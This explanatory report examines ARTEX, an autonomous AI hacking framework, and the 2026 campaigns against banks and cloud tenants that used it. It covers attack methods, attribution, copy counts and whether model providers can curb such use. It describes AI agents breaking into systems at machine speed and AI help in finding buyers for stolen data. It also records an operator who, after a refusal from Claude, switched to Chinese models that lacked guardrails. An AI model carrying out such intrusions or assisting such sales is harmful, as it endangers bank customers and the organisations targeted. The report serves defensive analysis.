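The agent could work that fast because it had no defences to break. A valid key gives an outsider the same access as the program it belongs to, so the agent only had to find a key, try it and copy whatever data the key gave access to. Getting into a bank through a flawed upload page involves more steps and more chances to fail. Microsoft's figure of under three hours for an intrusion by Storm-0940 may be a better guide to how long such an attack would take.

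Agents can also act quickly once they are inside a system. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) describes another of Amazon's decoy studies, which had no reported connection to ARTEX. An intruder found what looked like a tool for obtaining cloud credentials and tried the credentials within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, with no syntax errors. Some of these actions were meant to keep its access to the system, and others mapped the storage and user accounts. Amazon had moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

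The three campaigns Check Point described, by contrast, lasted between four days and two weeks. One attack takes a few minutes when everything goes well, but an operator with hundreds of targets also has to wait through all the failures, although waiting is a very small burden.

### Does ARTEX do anything new?

Microsoft says ARTEX doesn't introduce new attack techniques, and the operators' records mostly support this. Spider's Web notes that the agents in Check Point's study often relied on long-known mistakes, such as weak passwords and missing access controls. Amazon's records also show factory-set administrator passwords and half-finished installations. Google's researchers call the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective, according to Help Net Security.

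The same researchers also describe the tools as a "paradigm shift" because they can chain the steps of an attack together at machine speed. Every step in the attack on the cryptocurrency service's download files was old, but a person working through 292 targets by hand would probably never have got as far as finding the keys. The tools can therefore make old techniques a threat to companies that nobody previously thought worth the effort of attacking.

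Even stealing AI keys to carry out more theft has precedents. Criminals have long broken into cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Stolen AI keys, however, directly increase the attackers' ability to steal more keys.

Microsoft's statement describes how attackers have used ARTEX so far, not the most it could do. ARTEX can connect to stronger models than the cheap ones that dominated Check Point's sample, and some models are already very good at finding unknown flaws. Spider's Web mentions an OpenAI experiment in which an autonomous system found 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker with a similar system could use old techniques on flaws that defenders don't know about, and fixing known weaknesses would then protect them much less.

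### Can an unskilled person use it?

The FBI says ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch article on the FBI notice, *Hacken zonder vakkennis*, reports that South Korean President Lee Jae-myung has made much the same point.

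Check Point's databases give the claim some support. The operator only asked which target was closest to the goal, which takes no technical knowledge, and ended up with more than 300 stolen certificates. Leaving the console's database open to the internet doesn't suggest much expertise either.

But the records show what the operators typed, and an expert delegating work to ARTEX might type the same thing. Some ARTEX users clearly have other tools. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Censys found at least one other program it classes as a threat on about one in ten servers with an exposed ARTEX console. These programs included Cobalt Strike, which attackers used long before AI agents. The detailed instructions in Amazon's records also look like they came from people who knew which stolen keys would be valuable.

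A case from early 2026 is more useful here because Amazon judged the attacker unskilled. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian speaker who used commercial AI services, not ARTEX, to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries in less than six weeks. The attacker got in through weak passwords and management pages left open to the internet, and moved on to other targets when they met better security. Inside the networks, attempts at anything beyond the simplest automated routes "largely failed", according to Carrier Management (2026).

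So AI helped this person reach a great many targets but not get far with them. ARTEX may do better, since its planner can learn from a failed step and models have improved since February, but the cryptocurrency campaign followed a somewhat similar pattern. The agents got into real systems and then couldn't turn the access into money. Somebody who understood payment systems might have noticed early on that the withdrawals weren't going through and looked for the reason, but the operator gave the agents more victims instead.

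The FBI is probably right that an unskilled person can start a large campaign and break into badly protected systems. There is much less evidence that such a person can get through good defences or steal money from a bank. Stolen data is easier to profit from, because the thief can sell it to someone who knows how to use it.

### What this implies about Storm-3358

Nobody has published Storm-3358's instructions or its agents' logs, so any conclusion about how the group used ARTEX has to come from other people's campaigns. Those campaigns make it plausible that agents handled the break-ins, because they include close parallels to both flaws the group exploited, an unauthenticated file upload and a server-side request forgery. Check Point's agents repeatedly exploited similar missing login checks. According to Columbus Post, Amazon found attempts to use server-side request forgery to reach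 internal cloud services. But Storm-3358's members could still have exploited the flaws by hand.

Storm-3358 may have needed only one line of instructions to focus ARTEX on Southeast Asia, so that focus doesn't show how much people directed the attacks either. The attackers Amazon described gave their agents a list of countries and left them to find the victims.

The campaign's reach is also not a reliable guide to the group's size or skill. Two weeks of continuous work cost Check Point's certificate thief at most $1,500, so one person with a modest budget could have scanned a region's banks. An experienced gang could have done the same and used the time it saved to study the payment systems of the banks it got into.

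The lack of reported losses could mean that Storm-3358 broke into several banks and earned nothing, like the cryptocurrency thief. If its agents made the same mistake about successful replies, even the group's own records could overstate what it stole.

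## How does the campaign compare with other ARTEX attacks?

The best documented ARTEX attacks on financial companies took place in South Korea in late September and early October 2026. The victims published what they had lost, and the attacker left files publicly readable online. Neither kind of evidence is public for Storm-3358's campaign.

Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest banks, disclosed a leak on Thursday 1 October, and by Sunday seven financial companies had disclosed leaks. An early clue to which tool the attackers used came from a web server they had apparently used against Shinhan. Some of its pages contained the Chinese for "AI autonomous penetration test console", according to the SBS television report *제2금융권도 뚫렸다…동시다발로 덮친 'AI 해킹 공포'*.

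The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) describes the attackers probing less protected systems, such as those for employees, contractors and loan agents. They don't seem to have targeted the banks' core systems. At Shinhan they got into a service that outside brokers use to look up loans, much like the broker portal at Harbour Savings, the invented lender. Shinhan, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank had together spent nearly 124 billion won ($92 million) on information security the year before, so a large budget doesn't protect every minor system.

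The counts and detection times below come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. Most of the system descriptions come from 이 (2026), *해킹 공격에 줄줄이 뚫려⋯최대 4만여명 개인정보 유출*.

| Company | System breached | Whose data leaked | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan Bank | Loan look-up service for brokers | 25,727 customers | 15 hours 26 minutes |
| KB Kookmin Bank | Employees' mobile work-support system | 119 customers | 67 hours 41 minutes |
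| Hana Bank | Sales-support system | 89 customers | 41 hours 44 minutes |
| BNK Busan Bank | Employees' mobile sales-support system | 11 outsourced developers | Not reported |
| Yegaram Savings Bank | Server holding customer data | About 40,000 customers | Not reported |
| Welcome Savings Bank | Not reported | Up to 2,200 company records | Not reported |
| Hyundai Capital | Not reported | Some of its 146 mortgage loan agents | Not reported |

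Storm-0940 completed some of its intrusions in under three hours, so even Shinhan's 15 hours would give an attacker plenty of time.

None of these seven companies reported a leak of account passwords or card numbers, but the data is still useful to criminals. The Shinhan data included customers' incomes and the loan limits the bank had calculated for them. As Korea JoongAng Daily points out, a fraudster could phone a customer, mention a real loan application to sound credible, and ask them to install a malicious app. Changing a password afterwards doesn't help much.

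### How CrowdStrike traced the attacker

In an investigation published on 7 October, CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a single IP address, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). The server at that address hosted a copy of ARTEX and a folder that anyone could open. The folder contained a document in Chinese on how to carry out penetration tests, written as instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

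The document also contained the address of a second server, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main one. It too had open folders, which held ARTEX settings, records of past Claude Code sessions and the notes that Claude Code keeps between sessions. This is good evidence that one operator controlled both servers, but weaker evidence that the same operator caused every leak in the table.

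South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service listed 28 suspect IP addresses in 12 countries, according to The Korea Times' *28 IP addresses behind recent hacking attacks against Korean financial institutions* (2026). One person could have used all 28 by renting servers or relaying traffic through other people's machines, or there could have been several attackers. The regulator found some of the same addresses in more than one attack, which supports CrowdStrike's view that at least part of the wave had a common source.

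### What the attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code for

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attacker mainly used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into specific services. The attacker's copy of ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, from the family of cheap models that the FBI found most often on attackers' servers. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions.

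Claude Code helped the attacker look into selling stolen data. The attacker asked it where people usually sell stolen Korean data and wanted help finding Telegram groups that trade in it. An experienced data thief would probably know this already. No source reports that the attacker found a buyer.

The division of work may not have been strict. Claude Code could have done some of the hacking too, because the instructions in the open folder told it how to conduct penetration tests. Several news reports also say the attacker "asked Claude", but those questions may have gone to a different model, because the attacker also used Claude Code with at least two models from other companies.

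### How sure is CrowdStrike about who did it?

According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and is financially motivated, because the attacker used a Chinese-developed tool and wrote prompts in Chinese. The prompts are much stronger evidence than the tool, because anyone could download ARTEX. The attacker's questions about selling data are good evidence of a financial motive.

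Some headlines even described a particular person in China. The description came from a Claude Code session in which somebody supplied personal details and asked for a security researcher's résumé that listed results from the hacking. CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but warned that it could not definitively identify anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*. The details could be false, or the résumé could have been for somebody else. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

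### How many people, and how many banks?

Reports of the first wave give totals of about 66,000, 67,000 and 68,000. The individuals in the table add up to about 66,000, nearly all of them customers of Yegaram or Shinhan. *금융사 7곳 뚫렸다… 개인 6만6천명·법인 2200건 정보 유출* (예, 2026) gives the same figure and lists Welcome's 2,200 company records separately. Adding those records gives about 68,000, which includes company records as well as people.

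The Korea Times put the number at more than 67,000 people on 5 October, and the FBI later gave a figure of about 67,000. Neither gave a breakdown. The difference of a thousand hardly matters, because Yegaram's 40,000 is an estimate that investigators were still checking on 8 October, according to *개보위, 신한은행·예가람저축은행 해킹 사건 '중요사건' 지정* (최 and 서, 2026).

CrowdStrike's attacker may not have taken all of these people's records. CrowdStrike described breaches of one bank's loan enquiry service for brokers and another bank's mobile work-support system for employees. These match Shinhan and KB Kookmin, which together lost data on about 26,000 people. Yegaram's server, the source of the largest leak, fits neither description. The FBI attributes the theft of all 67,000 people's data to attacks with ARTEX. It may well be right, but the public evidence is weaker for the other 41,000.

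The counts of banks differ because some include failed attacks. The attackers targeted the country's five largest banks, but Woori and NH Nonghyup reported no leaks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*. A Reuters story in The Business Times counted at least nine banks that had disclosed attacks or that local media had named as targets. The seven companies in the table plus Woori and NH Nonghyup would make nine, although Hyundai Capital is a finance company, not a bank.

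Later totals are much larger but less informative about ARTEX. By 14 October, the attacks had hit 16 companies and exposed about 100,000 records. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, calls these attacks AI-driven in the headline but "suspected" in the text. The authorities were still investigating whether the additional attacks used AI or came from the same attacker, according to 서울신문's *‘금융권 연쇄 해킹’ 피해 16곳으로 늘어… 정보 유출 10만건* (2026). One of them hit a credit cooperative on 10 October, three days after CrowdStrike published its findings, so either the attacker continued after publication or someone else was responsible.

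*Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports 40 incidents at 37 companies from 30 September to 5 November, with more than 470,000 records leaked and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen. Only four of the 37 were commercial banks, and four banks had already disclosed leaks in the first few days, so most of the companies added later were probably smaller firms. Nobody has publicly tied the stolen money to ARTEX.

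### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

Storm-0940, which Microsoft links to the Chinese state, worked on a much larger scale than Storm-3358 and mainly wanted data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants* (2026). Its campaign began in September and targeted sectors including finance, defence and government.

The best-known part of the campaign went through ConnectWise, a company whose software helps IT firms manage their customers' systems. Its Cloud Backup service has standing permission from each customer to copy their Microsoft 365 data without anyone logging in. Storm-0940 stole the credentials the service used to identify itself to Microsoft. It could then try to enter each customer's tenant, the customer's own area of Microsoft's cloud, as if it were the backup service. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI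 agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* says it is uncertain how the group stole the credentials.

The Vanguard USA quotes Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX to attempt sign-ins to more than 2,250 tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". That rate probably comes from the group's separate, failed password-guessing run. That run targeted 327 accounts between 10 and 14 October and peaked at 2,900 failures per minute, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026).

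At 2,900 attempts a minute, the group would have got through all 2,250 tenants in less than a minute. Huntress, a security company that investigated the ConnectWise sign-ins, found that the attackers went through the tenants more slowly, in sorted order and a few seconds apart. To Huntress, this looked like "a script working from a target list". An AI agent can write and start such a script, so this doesn't rule out ARTEX. But working down a list doesn't require the judgement that distinguishes ARTEX from older tools.

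The group did much better with stolen credentials than with guessed passwords. Its fastest intrusions gave it control over important parts of an organisation's cloud systems. In one tenant, Huntress saw the backup application add itself to the top administrator role. The attackers also planted new credentials that would stay valid until 2028, so revoking the stolen ones would not necessarily have ended their access.

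### Why 2,250 attempts are not 2,250 breaches

Suppose three companies were on Storm-0940's list. The first had stopped using Cloud Backup and withdrawn its permission, so the sign-in failed. At the second, the sign-in worked, but the attackers moved on without opening anything. At the third, they made themselves administrators and copied the directors' emails. All three would be among the 2,250 tenants, even though the first was never breached and only the third lost data.

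Nobody has published the number of real breaches, which is below 2,250. Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October, and a day later it had found sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 of these "succeeded", but it is unclear whether this means tenants or sign-ins, some of them to the same tenant. Huntress may also have seen only part of the attack.

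Microsoft warned that even a successful sign-in "does not necessarily indicate that customer data was accessed or exfiltrated", according to Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*. ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had compromised its stored backups. The clearest harm was to the Cloud Backup service, which ConnectWise took offline. ConnectWise (2026) announced on 19 November that it had finished restoring the service, but each customer still had to renew its permission before backups would resume.

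Several reports blur these distinctions. The headline of Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) says the hackers used AI to breach more than 2,250 companies, but the article says most attempts failed. The FBI's notice says the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". This could mean only that the stolen credentials gave the group a chance to get in, but many readers will think the group did get in. The notice cites Microsoft's post for the figure, so it is not separate evidence of more breaches.

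### Crafty Falcon in India

Crafty Falcon, the subject of CERT-In's warning on 4 November, did take money. Its victims were non-bank lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. The warning updated one from 9 October, according to Rediff's *Cert-In Warns BFSI Sector Of AI-Assisted 'Crafty Falcon' Cyber Attacks* (2026). Some companies made repairs after receiving the earlier warning, but the attacker got in again.

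Crafty Falcon usually starts with a test system, a copy of a company's software that developers use to try out changes. It then gets into the real system, for example because both accept the same password, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector*. Crafty Falcon studies how the company's software makes payments and sends payment instructions that look like the company's own.

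Digital lenders make sense as targets because stealing from them can take much less work than robbing a bank. At Harbour Savings, a second employee might have to approve a $50,000 transfer. A digital lender that promises a loan within minutes can't easily wait for that approval, so its software may send a bank payment instructions that no employee has reviewed. An attacker who controls the software can send the same kind of instructions.

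Before a large transfer, Crafty Falcon sends tiny ones, such as a single rupee, to check that money moves. This avoids the mistake made by the agents in Check Point's study, which took a server's "success" message for a completed theft. The test transfers suggest that somebody behind the campaign understands payments, or has at least learned from failure. The attacks tend to come at weekends and on holidays, when fewer people are watching.

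CERT-In didn't say who the attackers were, where they were based, which companies they hit or how much they stole. Republic World's *CERT-In Flags Chinese-Linked AI Tools in Hacking Campaign Against Financial Firms* describes a theft that fits the pattern. Two lenders in Mumbai lost about $2 million on 8 and 9 October in more than 700 unauthorised transfers from their accounts at ICICI Bank, and a police complaint blamed compromised payment interfaces. CERT-In issued its first warning on 9 October but has not said that Crafty Falcon was responsible for the theft, so the $2 million can't yet be counted as part of the campaign's proceeds.

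ARTEX's role is also unclear, because CERT-In listed it alongside three other AI hacking tools (PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI) without saying publicly what each one did. Crafty Falcon shows that criminals who use ARTEX can steal money from financial companies, but ARTEX may only have found the test systems.

### Are the campaigns connected?

No source links Storm-3358, Storm-0940, Crafty Falcon or the attacker behind the Korean attacks to one another. CrowdStrike thought the Korean attacks were probably the work of an individual rather than a confirmed state-linked group, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Microsoft did not attribute the Korean attacks to Storm-0940, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. By late November, Microsoft had seen four more Chinese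 and North Korean state groups using ARTEX, Help Net Security reports.

The attacks have some similarities, but nobody has reported a shared server or account, which would be far better evidence of a link. The Korean attacker also wanted money, and a Chinese speaker could easily live in Cambodia. Crafty Falcon exploits file-upload flaws, as Storm-3358 did, but such flaws are common, and unrelated ARTEX users may leave similar traces.

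The Korean attacks are still the closest comparison for Storm-3358. They show that one person with cheap models could probably get into the minor systems of at least two large, well-funded banks within days, so it would not be surprising if Storm-3358 had done the same in Southeast Asia. The Korean public also learned of the leaks quickly. KB Kookmin, for example, announced its leak two days after noticing signs of it. No bank in Southeast Asia has made a similar announcement about Storm-3358, which could mean that the group mostly failed, or that the region's banks and regulators disclose less.

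| | Storm-3358 | Korean attacker | Storm-0940 | Crafty Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dates (2026)** | From October | Late September to early October | From September; ConnectWise attack in October | By early October; still active on 4 November |
| **Motive** | Money | Probably money | Data theft, aligned with the Chinese state | Money |
| **Targets** | Financial institutions, mainly in Southeast Asia | South Korean banks and other financial companies | Hundreds of organisations in many industries | Indian non-bank lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges |
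| **Way in** | Server-side request forgery and unauthenticated file upload | Systems for brokers and employees; exact flaws not reported | Stolen ConnectWise credentials; password guessing failed | Test systems open to the internet |
| **Confirmed harm** | Remote access tools installed; no losses reported | Data on about 26,000 people, if CrowdStrike's two systems belong to Shinhan and KB Kookmin; possibly about 66,000 | Unauthorised sign-ins at 162 or more organisations; about a month's disruption to a backup service | Unauthorised transfers and thefts from cryptocurrency wallets; total not published |
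| **Evidence** | Microsoft's account alone | The attacker's own files and the banks' disclosures | Sign-in records from Microsoft and Huntress; ConnectWise's confirmation | Victims' reports to CERT-In, which published no names |

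## Can ARTEX be kept from criminals?

ARTEX's developer, Li Puhua, withdrew the code on 8 October 2026, the day after CrowdStrike linked it to the attacks on South Korean banks. A GitHub notice gave "the misuse of the tool" as the reason, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Li wrote that the project would become closed source, with no new public versions or maintenance. Li also opposed any illegal use of the software and denied responsibility for it, but did not directly mention the Korean attacks.

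The withdrawal doesn't seem to have stopped Storm-3358, which Microsoft still listed among ARTEX's users on 25 November. iTnews reports that VAPOR PANDA only began using ARTEX on 17 October, nine days after the original code was withdrawn. It may have downloaded the tool earlier, but copies were still available after the withdrawal.

ARTEX runs on the operator's own server, so a copy works just as well without its developer. Li could stop handing out the code, but no source describes a way for Li to disable other people's copies.

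### Why the copies survived

GitHub users can copy a project with a few clicks and maintain the copy, called a fork, independently. Deleting a public original normally leaves its forks in place. ARTEX had more than 12,000 forks by the time Li withdrew it. Help Net Security attributes this figure to Google's researchers, while Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a weaker source, attributes it to the security company Datadog.

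The number of forks looks high next to the FBI's estimate of 1,500 to 2,000 stars, because popular projects usually have more stars than forks. Automated accounts may have made many of the copies. UA.News' *超过800个开放Artex系统在网上被发现*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, mentions only dozens of copies still on code-sharing sites after the withdrawal.

A criminal needs only one copy, so the exact number makes little difference. More importantly, some people still maintain their forks, IT-Online reports. Without that maintenance, ARTEX might have gradually stopped working as the tools and model services around it changed. Some versions have new names, including ScopeWeaver, a localised version, and AntiFox, a clone that attackers have used to steal logins and get into Amazon cloud accounts, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups*.

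Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said on 13 November that requests for AI hacking tools had risen more than tenfold since the withdrawal, according to *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse* (Fu, 2026). It also said that ARTEX and its copies made up 60% of the AI hacking tools available online. The rise doesn't show that the withdrawal backfired, because CrowdStrike's findings had made ARTEX famous a day earlier and some of the requests probably came from researchers.

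### Who owns ARTEX now?

In November, the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a version called ARTEX PRO, according to Help Net Security. In Freedom Bunker's slightly different account, ThreatBook says ARTEX began as a personal project by one of its engineers (presumably Li).

Both accounts could be true if the engineer wrote the code independently and ThreatBook took it over later. If ARTEX was a private project until the autumn, ThreatBook may have had nothing to do with its release. If ThreatBook owned it from the start, a security company may have given criminals a powerful tool for free. None of the coverage includes the date ThreatBook's ownership began, and Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks.

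UA.News describes the withdrawal as a move to closed distribution for paying customers, which makes it sound partly commercial. Li's notice, as quoted by The Straits Times, doesn't mention a paid version, so UA.News may be describing the withdrawal in hindsight.

According to Fu, ThreatBook says it sells ARTEX PRO only to vetted businesses and that the product blocks unauthorised access and high-risk attacks. These limits are more believable in a closed product than in an open one, where anyone can remove them, but no outsider has published a test of them. ThreatBook sells ARTEX PRO alongside an enterprise edition of CyberStrikeAI, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026). CyberStrikeAI is another of the tools that Crafty Falcon used against Indian lenders.

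But the FBI lists ARTEX PRO with the forks and archived copies that keep the framework available to attackers, though no source ties the paid version to a particular attack. ThreatBook's vetting probably makes little difference for now, because a criminal the company turns away can use a free copy.

### How many copies are running?

Security companies have tried to measure ARTEX's spread by scanning the internet for its consoles. *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports Censys's count of consoles and Infrawatch's figure for variants. IT-Online reports Check Point's count of consoles.

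| Company | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | Servers with a console open to the internet | 1,465 |
| Censys | The same, leaving out two blocks of identical hosting | About 815 |
| Check Point | Servers that host or once hosted a console | 2,557 |
| Check Point | Consoles live and open to the internet at the time | 1,608 |
| Infrawatch | Different versions of ARTEX | More than 130 |

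Censys and Check Point both published counts of live consoles on 5 November, and the two are within about 10% of each other. The FBI's figure of "over 1,600" seems to be Check Point's number, so it isn't independent confirmation. Spider's Web reports more than 1,800, which matches neither company's count. A headline in The Hacker News reports 7,596 new consoles after the takedown. That is probably a running total, in which an operator who moves to a new server every few days would be counted many times.

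About 650 of the consoles Censys found were in two blocks of identically configured hosting. One customer may have set up hundreds of them from a template, or a hosting company may offer servers with ARTEX already installed. Some could be researchers' decoys. The remaining 815 look distinct, but they may belong to fewer than 815 operators, since the certificate thief in Check Point's study ran two consoles at once.

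Censys counted 815 of these consoles reachable from the internet, but a reachable console may still require a login. Check Point found only ten with fully readable databases. UA.News says that anyone could open more than 800 of the systems without a password, which probably misreads the Censys count.

The counts may also include authorised testers. Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher behind its count, told TechCrunch that some of the consoles may belong to them. Other software on the same server is only a rough guide to who runs a console, because Censys's list of threats includes Li's ordinary scanning program, ScopeSentry. A server with both ARTEX and ScopeSentry might well belong to a tester who likes Li's work.

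Scans miss any console behind a firewall or on a private network. ARTEX can attack without an open console, so careful criminals and careful testers would both hide theirs. There are therefore probably more copies than any of the live counts show, but the share that criminals run is unknown. Storm-3358's own console may be missing from all of the counts.

Infrawatch's figure measures something different, because a variant is a changed version of the code and hundreds of servers may run the same one. If the count of 12,000 forks is right, most are probably unchanged copies.

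### Can the companies behind the models stop it?

ARTEX can't attack anything without a model, so model providers might be able to stop attacks that its developer couldn't. Check Point's ten open databases give the best evidence of which models operators choose. Chinese models dominated, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, and only three of the ten copies were set up to use American models. Check Point saw guardrails triggered only when an operator used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

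The refusal kept Claude out of that part of the attack but probably didn't hinder the operator much. It is also a single case. The other American models may have had weaker guardrails, or the operators may hardly have used those models.

Many operators would probably choose Chinese models even if Claude never refused anything. The FBI attributes the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash models to their capability, low price and lack of observable guardrails. Chinese models can cost up to 90% less than American ones, according to Fu. The certificate thief's bill for three usable certificates was $700 to $1,500. At ten times the price, it would have been $7,000 to $15,000.

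A provider that runs a model for its customers can see their requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and warn victims. Fu reports that in September 2025, Anthropic detected Chinese state-backed hackers using Claude against about 30 organisations, but the hackers had already got into a handful of them.

Deciding what a model should refuse is also hard because the model, like other software, can't check whether a system's owner has consented to a test. If it refuses both testers and criminals, testers lose a useful tool. A provider could instead ask testers to prove who they are before giving them fuller access, but this would only screen its own customers.

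Attackers also get models without opening an account in their own name. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) lists stolen credentials, criminal services and freely available models that attackers run themselves, alongside abuse of ordinary commercial accounts. In one operation, attackers stole nearly 3,000 keys and logins for AI services in seven weeks, according to InfoCom's *Νέα έκθεση της Check Point Research για τον τριπλό ρόλο του AI* (2026). A provider can cancel a stolen key once it notices the misuse, but the customer's own software may then stop working.

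Resellers can make it harder for model providers to spot criminals. Censys found 43 ARTEX servers that also ran software for pooling or reselling access to models. A provider that supplies a reseller may see one large account with many people's requests mixed together. The reseller can more easily spot a criminal among its customers, but it has less reason to look, especially if criminals are its main customers. ARTEX can also switch to another provider when one account reaches its limit, as @IT explains, so closing a single account may interrupt an attack only briefly.

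Open-weight models are the hardest to control. A company that releases one publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. The company can't see these users' requests or cut off their access. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI risks to the public, told Fu that anyone can modify such models, including by removing their guardrails. A later release with better guardrails doesn't affect the copies people already have.

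Running a large model privately is expensive, though. VAPOR PANDA's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion, according to iTnews, and few small-time criminals own machines that could process that much text quickly. Many probably pay a company to run the model instead. Most of the reported attackers also seem to use Chinese models, so DeepSeek and other hosts of open-weight models could do more about ARTEX than Anthropic can. If only DeepSeek acted, its criminal customers could switch to another host of the same model, probably at a somewhat higher price.

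### Should anyone publish a tool like this?

Li said ARTEX was meant to help organisations test their own security, and many of them need the help. Al-Sibai's *AI Seizes Top Spot on Leaderboard for White Hat Hackers* quotes Oege de Moor, founder of the automated testing company XBOW, as saying that a manual penetration test costs about $18,000 on average and can take weeks, so businesses often put it off. De Moor sells an automated alternative, so his estimate is not neutral. But if model fees are as low as those the certificate thief paid, a small savings bank could afford to check its forgotten portals much more often than it does now. WorkOS started testing its own systems with ARTEX after a researcher's agent broke into one of them.

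An organisation could get much of this benefit without a public release by buying a service such as XBOW's or a vetted product, though the smallest organisations may not pay for one. A free tool protects only the organisations that run it and repair what it finds, while criminals can use it against everyone. A savings bank with too few staff to fix its broker portal gains nothing from ARTEX's release and becomes easier to rob.

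Criminals also adopted ARTEX quickly. Google's researchers had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, using it since late August, about a month after its release. A large bank could easily take longer than that to decide whether to allow it on its network.

Publishers of attack tools can reply that criminals would have used something else, which is partly true. Censys found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of the ARTEX servers. People had downloaded Villager, an earlier free tool, more than 10,000 times since July 2025, according to ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor*. The hackers Anthropic detected in 2025 built their own framework.

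A state-backed group can do that, but the attacker in South Korea, who had to ask an AI where people sell stolen data, probably couldn't. Publication makes the most difference to people like that. The argument is also unsatisfying because the developer of every free attack tool can point to all the others, so it would excuse each of them even if the tools together did a great deal of harm.

Judging by the public record, ARTEX's release looks like a mistake. Criminals and spies have used it against hundreds of organisations, while WorkOS is the only named company these sources describe as testing itself with it. The record underreports defensive use, since a company that finds and fixes a security flaw has no reason to announce it. Still, there would have to be many unreported fixes to make up for the attacks.

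A developer could publish the tool with limits, such as requiring operators to prove that they control a target before the agents start. If the code were open, someone would probably remove that check within days. The check would be more likely to last if the tool ran only as a service on the developer's servers.

### Would the Cobalt Strike approach work?

Cobalt Strike is the most encouraging precedent for reducing criminal use of a testing tool. Fortra sells it to security testers, who use it to imitate an intruder by controlling machines they have broken into. Criminals have used unlicensed copies for years. In March 2025, Fortra and Microsoft announced a campaign against more than 200 malicious domains, and ITPro reports that daily malicious use fell by 80% as a result.

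Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Team Tool Developer Shellter Admits ‘Misuse’ by Adversaries* describes the 80% as a fall in the number of copies seen in the wild, and credits this partly to Operation Morpheus, a police operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency. Attacks may have fallen by less, because the remaining copies could be the ones used most. Fortra also has an interest in the figure, and some criminals may have switched to other tools. Even so, the action probably made Cobalt Strike harder for criminals to use.

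Fortra had a legal advantage that ARTEX's developer lacks. It never allowed free copying, so it could demand that hosting companies remove unlicensed copies. Fu calls the remaining copies of ARTEX "pirated", but open-source licences normally let people keep copying and changing code that the owner has already released. ThreatBook might have a stronger claim if its engineer published company code without permission, because it could argue that the licence was never valid and ask GitHub to remove the forks. No source reports that ThreatBook has tried this, and removing the forks would not stop criminals who already have a copy from using it.

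Vetting customers, as Fortra does and ThreatBook says it does, works reasonably well but not perfectly. Shellter, which helps testers get past security software, vetted its buyers and reported no misuse for more than two years. Then the security company Elastic found criminals using a customer's copy to install programs that steal information. Shellter used Elastic's samples to identify the customer and withhold the next version. Li has no customer list for ARTEX's forks, and their users can get new versions from each other.

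Server takedowns could be the easiest part of the Cobalt Strike campaign to repeat with ARTEX. The two blocks of identical hosting hold about 44% of the open consoles that Censys found, so a few hosting companies might be able to shut down a large share of them. About half of the consoles were in the United States, within reach of its courts.

Early action might have helped in South Korea. The attacker's folders had been open to the internet since mid-August, according to TechRadar, about six weeks before the first bank disclosed a leak. Fewer than ten new consoles were appearing each week at the time, so one researcher could have looked at all of them, though few people had a reason to yet.

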